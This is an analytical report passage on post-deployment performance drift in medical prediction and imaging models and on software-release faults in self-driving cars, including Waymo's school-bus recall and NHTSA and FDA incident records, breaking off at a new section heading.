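Changing a model's threshold is not always enough to restore its performance. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that models did worse on an unfamiliar scanner in 11 of 14 experiments. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and smallest for CT. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), models that classify white blood cells became both less accurate and less well calibrated on images from other scanners. Their accuracy on familiar images did not predict which would perform best on the unfamiliar ones. However, the images came from different collections, which may have differed in more than the scanner.

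CT models can also lose sensitivity when scans contain less detail. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a lung nodule detection model on scans from 21 patients under five imaging conditions. With slices 5 mm thick, the model found fewer nodules than under the other conditions at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The thick slices may have blurred small nodules beyond recovery, or they may have lowered all the model's scores, which would also reduce sensitivity at every threshold. Telling the two apart would require lowering the threshold until sensitivity recovered and then counting the false alarms.

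Updated imaging software can even improve the performance of an unchanged model. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is, since cancers tend to be stiffer. They trained models on measurements from the old software, then tested them on 385 patients measured with both the old and the new. The new software covers a wider range of stiffness, and the average reading rose by more than half. One model's AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and another's from 0.872 to 0.934, while a third's fell from 0.894 to 0.847. All three models were trained on the same data, so knowing how the update changed the measurements would not have been enough to predict its effect on any one of them.

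In mammography and pathology, at least, a model often still ranks cases well after a scanner change that makes its threshold unsuitable. A good AUC before release is therefore some reason to expect a good AUC on the next scanner, but it is little help in predicting how many patients the model will flag there. Nobody knows how often a scanner change causes this problem in practice, because most of these studies were designed to look for problems and none counts the scanner updates that made no difference.

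## Hospital prediction models followed over several years

Many hospital models predict events such as sepsis, kidney injury or death from diagnoses, blood results, drugs and past admissions instead of images. A new records system or a change in how often doctors order blood tests can affect these models, but a new scanner rarely does. Researchers have followed some of them for about a decade, usually by running an old model on later records rather than by monitoring it in use.

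### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop kidney injury during their hospital stay. They trained the models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them, unchanged, on the next nine years of admissions.

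All seven models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with AUCs of around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would overestimate the risk by about a quarter. The patient population also got older, and more patients had a history of cancer or diabetes, which would tend to raise predictions while the true rate was falling.

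The regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, overestimated risk by more each year. The random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and the neural network overestimated it only slightly, and by about the same amount each year. Davis (2017) concluded in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* that regression models need more frequent updates, but this may not hold elsewhere. In the same thesis, one regression model for deaths within 30 days drifted about as little as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later years, while the tree-based models made predictions that were too extreme.

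Calibration can get much worse than it did in the veterans' hospitals. EuroSCORE is an older formula that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted that 7.6% would die, and 2.8% did.

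### New records systems and live data

A model can also lose its ability to rank patients if a hospital changes how it stores data. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. In 2008 the hospital switched to a new records system, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from code 211 to 220045, so a model trained on the old codes no longer received a heart rate.

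The researchers retrained their models every year on all earlier records, but the AUC of a random forest that predicted deaths still fell by up to 0.29. In the first year of the new system, the earlier records contained no examples of the new codes. Most of the models then recovered slowly, though one neural network began to improve after about two years of new data. When the researchers sorted the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical groups, which put both heart rate codes in the same group, the random forest's AUC fell by at most 0.06.

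The failure came more from data handling than from a change in medicine, and a hospital that plans a new system could translate the codes in advance. But an ordinary test before release might not reveal the weakness. The random forest using raw codes had an AUC of 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years at random, so that the training data included both systems. Its AUC averaged 0.76 when they tested it on each year in turn, using only earlier years for training.

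Performance can also change as soon as a model goes live, because researchers usually develop models on tidied data. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model at the University of Michigan that predicts infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They ran it on live data for 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021, without showing staff the scores. Later they extracted the same patients' data from the research database, which let them separate the effect of using live data from the effect of changes over time.

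| Period | Data source | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The model ranked patients no worse after a year, but the switch to live data lowered the AUC by 0.016. Both effects are small enough to be due to chance. Some of the loss came from the medication history in the live data. In the first half of the year, replacing only that history with the research version raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and long gaps in the data explained most of the largest differences in score.

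The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. It got worse mainly with time. Only about 0.7% of the patients became infected, and a model that gave everyone a 0.7% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's Brier scores were far above that in both years because its predictions were far too high to read as risks. At a fixed threshold, the share of flagged patients who became infected fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so staff acting on the flags would have had to check about 38 patients per infection instead of 28.

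### Sepsis alerts and cancer prognosis in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a records software company. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% in the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% in the third week after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

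Part of the rise came from a drop in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, after hospitals cancelled elective surgery. If the number of patients triggering alerts had stayed at 953, their share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose, by 43% to 1,363 a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the extra ones may have been correct. Many of the patients were very ill, though a routine designed for bacterial sepsis might not have suited them.

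A cancer model had the opposite problem and began to miss more deaths. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed the model, which prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days is at least 10%. Across 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020, the share of deaths the model missed rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% in the second half of 2020, although overall mortality was similar in the two periods.

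Missing blood tests probably contributed. The share of appointments with no recent blood test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the model gave these patients an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. Patients without blood tests were usually fairly well before the pandemic, but during it some were ill and had stayed at home. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), a later account of the same work, reports that discrimination and calibration did not fall markedly. A hospital that checked only those measures could have failed to notice that the model was missing patients.

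Other models continued to perform well during the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records up to 2021. The full data covered about 370,000 cases. They found no significant change in AUC from year to year and no surge in alerts. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change the models' estimated benefit for treatment decisions. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the company that developed the models, and the test covered only three or four years.

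### A risk score for seven million veterans

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study, covering 7.2 million US veterans. It examines a score that the veterans' health service uses to rank patients by their risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. The researchers applied one fixed version of the score to each December's records from 2016 to 2020 and treated the top 10% of patients as high-risk.

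The share of flagged veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% in the first year to 14.3% in the last. The researchers call this performance drift and estimate that it added 18,288 false alarms, but their yearly counts suggest a simpler explanation.

| Scores from December | Died or went into hospital | Share of those whom the model flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
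| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14% |

The model found about half of the veterans at risk every year. Because it always flags the top 10%,

share of flags that are correct = share of cases found × outcome rate ÷ 10%

If the model had found the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the share of flags that were correct to about 14.4%. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from fewer veterans dying or being hospitalized, while the model ranked them about as well as before. The extra false alarms still matter to a clinic with limited staff, but a better model might not have avoided them.

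Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. The biggest drop was between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, mostly before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. Their pre-pandemic comparison ends with the 2018 scores and their pandemic comparison starts with the 2019 scores, so neither includes this drop.

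*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) tested a lung cancer model on patients diagnosed later than those in its training data, in a period that included the pandemic. The model had an AUC of 0.84 and stayed calibrated without adjustment. It used only cancer registry data available at diagnosis. Registries record data more uniformly than hospitals do, which may have helped.

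### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Papers on medical AI often cite a finding that 91% of models get worse over time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets and found that performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations.

Only four of the datasets came from healthcare, and they covered outpatients' waiting times for examinations. Of the rest, 15 covered flight delays at US airports, 11 share prices and two the weather in Basel. None of the models diagnosed a disease or predicted a patient's health, and no hospital had deployed them.

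The method also differs from medical practice. The researchers trained each model on a single year of data, simulated its use at random later dates, and compared its error with the error at the time of training. They chose datasets without abrupt changes, but the worst failures in hospitals have tended to follow abrupt changes, such as a new records system. The 91% includes gradual declines as well as sudden ones, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a typical model lost. Some combinations stayed accurate for years, including one that predicted how long patients would wait.

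The study is good evidence that a model can get worse even when its data looks stable. In one case, a neural network began to fail after a year while a regression model on the same data stayed accurate. But the share of medical AI models that get worse could be higher or lower than the study's 91%. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that most clinical models lose substantial effectiveness within years of deployment. Estimating the share for medical AI would require following a representative sample of deployed models, which nobody seems to have done.

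### Recalibration, retraining and models built to last

The cheapest remedy for a miscalibrated model is recalibration, which adjusts its predicted risks without retraining it. A common version is

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

where a moves all the risks up or down and b makes them more or less extreme. If only the rate of kidney injury had changed in the veterans' hospitals, b would be 1 and a would be about −0.23, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.79. A predicted risk of 20% would become 16.5%.

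Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it can't restore a model that has lost its heart-rate data, and it wouldn't change which veterans are in the top 10%. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the growth of remote appointments.

Retraining can improve calibration too. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated several years of use. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 for a model that never changed. The unchanged model's errors tended to be in the same direction, so recalibration might have fixed much of the difference with less effort. In the earlier simulation of adult emergency admissions, retraining every three months was no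 better than every six. Davis and colleagues argue that hospitals should update models when performance is changing quickly rather than on a fixed yearly or twice-yearly schedule.

Xiong and colleagues propose a third approach, called ADAPT, which tries to make a model last longer without retraining. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models, and keep the mixtures that still predict current patients reasonably well. These stand for plausible futures.
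3. Choose the model whose worst performance across those futures is as good as possible.

They tested it on records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, from 2005 to 2021. The models predicted suicide attempts within a year among patients with mental health diagnoses. To measure ageing, the researchers compared an old model with a new one on the same patients:

loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) ÷ (AUC of new model − 0.5)

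For example, a 10% loss from an AUC of 0.80 means an AUC of 0.77.

| Method | Average AUC in the year of training | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% |
| One model trained on all past years | 0.800 | 12.1% |
| Latest year only | 0.763 | More than 17% |
| Best worst case over all past years | 0.730 | 5.2% |

The last method's AUC fell most slowly but was the lowest to begin with. ADAPT had the highest initial AUC, which fell 2.6% after two years, about half as much as that of the model trained on all past years. ADAPT also did best when the researchers moved the models to Duke University's hospitals and tested them on patients from 2020.

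These results are promising, but Xiong and colleagues measured only AUC, and calibration often drifts first. They also tested ADAPT on stored records, so it has not yet been shown to work in a clinic. The method assumes that the future will resemble a mixture of past and present, and they acknowledge that something like a new pandemic would need other measures.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

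Even with millions of records, researchers often can't tell why a model's results changed. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs whose values had shifted noticeably by 2020, including office visits, remote appointments and blood pressure. They retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, but the decline was no smaller. They did not measure whether the links between the inputs and the outcome had changed. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that tests for a change in inputs usually assume those links are stable, an assumption that typically can't be verified without a separate test.

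The outcome may also mean something different from one year to the next. Fewer hospital admissions could mean that veterans were healthier, or that ill veterans stayed away. The health service used the model's scores to manage care, which may itself have prevented some admissions.

Changes in diagnostic coding also make these results harder to interpret. In the German study, doctors' discharge codes defined sepsis and delirium, while clinical criteria defined kidney injury. Only the two conditions defined by codes showed a calibration shift, so the hospitals' coding may have changed rather than their patients. But kidney injury was at least seven times as common as either of the others, which makes its calibration easier to measure. In the suicide study, diagnostic codes supplied many of the model's inputs and defined a suicide attempt, and American hospitals switched to a new coding system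 partway through.

EuroSCORE's predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while deaths fell. Surgeons may have operated on sicker patients, or recorded the illnesses of similar patients more fully. Better surgery and aftercare could explain the fall in deaths. The totals are consistent with any mixture of these explanations, and each would require a different correction to the formula.

Ötles and colleagues could isolate the effect of live data by running their model twice on the same patients. No similar comparison exists for a pandemic, which changes the patients, their treatment and how staff record it at nearly every hospital at once.

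## Vehicle releases that changed driving behaviour

Medical researchers can run an old model on stored records and check where it failed. With self-driving cars, usually only the operator can do this, because it keeps the recordings and the earlier software. When a release changes how the cars drive, everyone else tends to find out after something has gone wrong on the road, often from filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

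A company that finds a safety defect files a recall with NHTSA. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company may have installed on every car before it files. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query, which may lead it to demand another recall.

### The release that led Waymo cars past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own description of the defect, gives the fullest account of the cause.

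Waymo's cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, these features did not cause the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The failure then went like this:

1. A car slows or stops for a school bus.
2. The new prediction method leads the system to conclude that the car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
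3. The older feature makes getting out of the way more important than staying still.
4. The car drives on while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.

Suppose the older feature makes the car move whenever the system estimates at least a 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus. If the old prediction method estimated 20% beside a stopped school bus and the new one estimates 60%, the car starts to move, although nobody has changed the feature. These numbers are invented, but engineers could miss this kind of fault if they tested the new method without the older feature. The new method might even be more accurate on average.

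An update clearly caused this fault. Waymo did not say in the filing whether the change involved retrained weights or only the code around them, or why its tests before release missed the problem.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
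| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo rolls out the hotfix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's monitoring detected a 22 September event in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo identified it only later as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and past its left side while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report of that incident as the reason for the agency's investigation. The two descriptions differ on whether the car stopped, so it is unclear whether they concern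 the same event.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. The hotfix rollout began 44 days after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Waymo reported no collisions linked to the fault, so monitoring the crash rate alone would not have detected it.

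With the hotfix, the system no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release also improved its behaviour around school buses in other ways.

### What happened after the fix

In a letter of 20 November, the Austin Independent School District in Texas complained that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. Five of these incidents came after Waymo had written on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

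Those five passes are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. All 19 passes happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish the rollout until 17 November.

FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin bus on 1 December. This incident is harder to dismiss because it happened two weeks after the rollout ended. The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. "Another two or three violations" followed, according to the district's transport director, who is quoted in an article on the Oregon Legislature's website.

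The school district asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin while children were travelling to and from school. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the updates had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

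An assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Until Waymo sends out new software, the whole fleet can repeat a mistake that one car has already made.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

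Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating this incident and the similar ones in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not determined the cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

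Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents may have happened in the winter, or some may not have led to a citation.

### Why the incidents may have continued

Waymo's fix may have been incomplete. It changed one priority in the software, but the new prediction method might still have misjudged some school buses in other ways. The incident on 1 December fits this explanation, but nobody outside Waymo can confirm it without seeing what the system predicted at the time.

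Some incidents had causes other than the fault described in the recall. On 12 January the car sent a request for help and received a wrong answer. Austin's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that some cars did not stop at all before approaching a bus. The recall describes cars that were already stopping or had stopped, so a car that never slowed down may have had another problem, such as failing to recognise the bus. Waymo first said of the Atlanta incident, in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, that the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car.

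Waymo's cars had probably also passed school buses before the August release. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations "since May 2025". Unless May is only when the schools started counting, at least one violation came before the release and so must have had another cause. In Austin, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves out at least seven of the 19 passes up to mid-November. Waymo may have attributed those to other causes, or not known about them.

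More reporting would also raise the number of known incidents. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found the violations when the Atlanta incident prompted it to check its bus camera footage. After that, the district, journalists and regulators were watching for new cases.

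Increased driving could also account for NHTSA's "majority", even if the fix worked fairly well. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished rolling out the fix. About 36 school weeks then passed before the recall query, and the fleet was growing. If the fleet averaged 2 million miles a week in the first period and 3 million in the second, it drove six times as far in school weeks after the fix. The incident rate per mile could then have fallen by 80% and most incidents would still have come after the fix.

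That estimate is too favourable to Waymo if the incidents, like the citations, stopped in March, because they would all have happened in about 15 school weeks. At 2.5 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about twice as far in that time as in the nine weeks before the fix. If most incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile could not have fallen by more than about half, although better reporting could hide a larger improvement.

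Austin's public count suggests that the fix helped but did not solve the problem. The school district's total rose from 19 in mid-November to 23 when the NTSB opened its inquiry on 23 January. Allowing for holidays, those four incidents happened over about seven school weeks, so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to 0.6. Chance alone would produce a fall this large about one time in 20. NHTSA must be using other incidents as well, because if it counted all 19 of Austin's earlier ones, it would need at least 20 later ones to make a majority, and Austin's count added only four.

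These explanations can all be partly true. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, requested the information needed to separate them: the exact software version in each incident, a description of the remote assistants' role, video of each event, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The encounter counts would let NHTSA calculate how often cars passed a stopped bus, as a share of encounters, before and after the fix.

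NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. No public evidence links the collision to the school-bus fault or to a particular release.

### Tesla's updates and Waymo's honking cars

Some faults caused by updates are discovered much faster. In October 2021, Tesla began sending customers version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. The next day, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company was returning to version 10.2, and Tesla released a corrected version within days.

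Tesla then recalled 11,704 vehicles. It told NHTSA that a communication failure between two chips in the car had made some of the neural networks run less consistently. As a result, the system misjudged the speed of other vehicles. The networks' weights could have been good, and a test that ran the networks on recorded video in a data centre might have missed the problem.

Tesla's fault was found sooner than Waymo's school-bus fault, probably because every Tesla had a driver who could hear the warnings and feel the braking, and because the fault could appear in ordinary traffic. Waymo's fault appeared only around stopped school buses, often with nobody in the car to notice.

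A change in sensors can affect driving much as a software update does. In May 2021, Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, so their driver assistance relied on cameras. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 416,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after receiving 354 complaints about unexpected braking in nine months. The timing suggests that removing radar may have contributed, but some of the 2021 cars still had radar and Tesla also changed the software during this period, so the complaints alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

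Tesla's Autopilot recall is the closest parallel to the school-bus query. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them an update with stronger checks that drivers were paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later turn it off. An update can therefore reach every car without having its full effect, which also depends on what drivers do. Waymo owns its fleet and doesn't depend on drivers in this way, but the remote assistant's wrong answer shows that its cars can still depend on people.

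Waymo added a feature to prevent low-speed collisions by sounding the horn if another car reversed too close. It worked well in the city, but in the summer of 2024, in a San Francisco car park where Waymo cars waited between rides, they kept reversing near one another and honking, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo changed the software after neighbours complained.

Each car did only what it was designed to do. The problem came from having many cars with the same feature in one place, so testing a single Waymo car would not have found it, however many miles it drove.

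### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls include faults that the company did not trace to a particular update. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, dating back to 17 March 2022.

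Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not change how they would respond to one. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

The freeway problem has been more persistent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles, also with systems dating back to March 2022. The cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo said the system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and that both could happen together.

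| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
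| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven closed-lane incidents | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California banned it |

The autumn figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and the next listed incidents came about three months later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

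A new recall in November covers all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which police weave across the lanes to slow traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes this as a social situation that human drivers tend to understand even the first time they see it.

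The autumn incidents do not necessarily mean that the June update failed, because they may have involved different kinds of closure. The new recall refers to "closed freeway lanes", which is broader than construction zones. There is also no public evidence that the update made anything worse.

Wider operation probably helped to expose both faults. A fault in handling freeway construction zones can show up only once cars use freeways. According to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The first freeway incident in the June recall came five months later. The fleet was also growing, which increased the chances of a car meeting a flood or a closed lane.

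The March 2022 date shows which systems Waymo included in the recalls, but it doesn't prove that a car from 2022 would have made the same mistake. A later release could have made the fault more likely. Waymo could check by running the old versions on recordings of the 2026 incidents. If those versions also drove into the water or between the cones, wider operation would be the better explanation.

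The 13 freeway incidents in April and May happened on only three dates. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same confusing closure, so the 13 incidents may reflect only a few different situations. A fleet can therefore drive for months without a failure and then have seven in one day, which violates the assumption in simple reliability formulas that each mile is independent of the others.

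Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 for cars that stop for a police officer's hand signals but may not stay stopped. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the recall covers software from before a 17 September update. The recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

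The hand-signal problem looks similar to the school-bus fault, since in both cases the car stopped correctly and then started too soon. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed both faults. They may still have different causes, and Waymo has not publicly linked the hand-signal problem to an earlier release.

### What the cases can't show about frequency

A good recall report can establish how a fault occurred from only a handful of events. Waymo could trace the school-bus fault because it had recordings of the cars' decisions and knew what each release had changed. The account is Waymo's own, of its own mistake, but it is specific enough for NHTSA to check against the recordings.

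How often Waymo cars pass stopped school buses illegally, compared with human drivers, is much harder to establish. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week in autumn 2025 was about 0.8% of that. If Waymo cars made up 0.1% of the traffic that encountered stopped school buses, they were about eight times as likely as the average vehicle to pass one illegally, but if they made up 2%, they were less than half as likely. The public figures don't include this share, so they can't be used to confirm or refute Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers.

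The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Austin could count the violations because its buses had cameras and someone reviewed the footage. A fault that makes cars cut in slightly too close to cyclists might occur far more often and leave no record outside the company. Updates that improve a car's driving rarely lead to a filing, so recall reports cannot show what share of releases do harm.

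## What crash, recall and adverse-event records show

Recall reports describe individual faults, and no public US record supplies all the data needed to tell whether an update made failures more common. Researchers need the number of failures and the amount of use, in miles driven or patients scanned, to estimate how often deployed systems fail. They also need the software version to compare failure rates before and after an update.

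### What goes into the records

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system or advanced driver assistance. The current version, which the Department of Transportation says took effect on 16 June 2025, eased some of the reporting duties (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). Companies previously had to report incidents as small as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. Any fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could be due to the new rules.

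When companies report a crash to NHTSA, they give the version of the automation the car was running, a description of the crash, and whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed it for, but they can claim that any of these is confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects that such claims can hide critical details from safety researchers.

Self-driving companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless miles, but IIHS found that other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

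The FDA keeps a database of medical device adverse events called MAUDE. Makers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would probably cause them if they happened again. Doctors and patients can also send reports. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main fields in the database, which include the device's name, the dates and a written description, but not the software version. The FDA lists recalls in a separate database.

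| Record | Software version | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports to NHTSA | Companies report it | Not if the company claims confidentiality |
| Waymo's safety data | Waymo mostly pools its releases | No |
| FDA adverse-event reports | Only if someone mentions it in the description | Yes, where it appears |
| FDA recall records | Some include it | Yes, where it appears |

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

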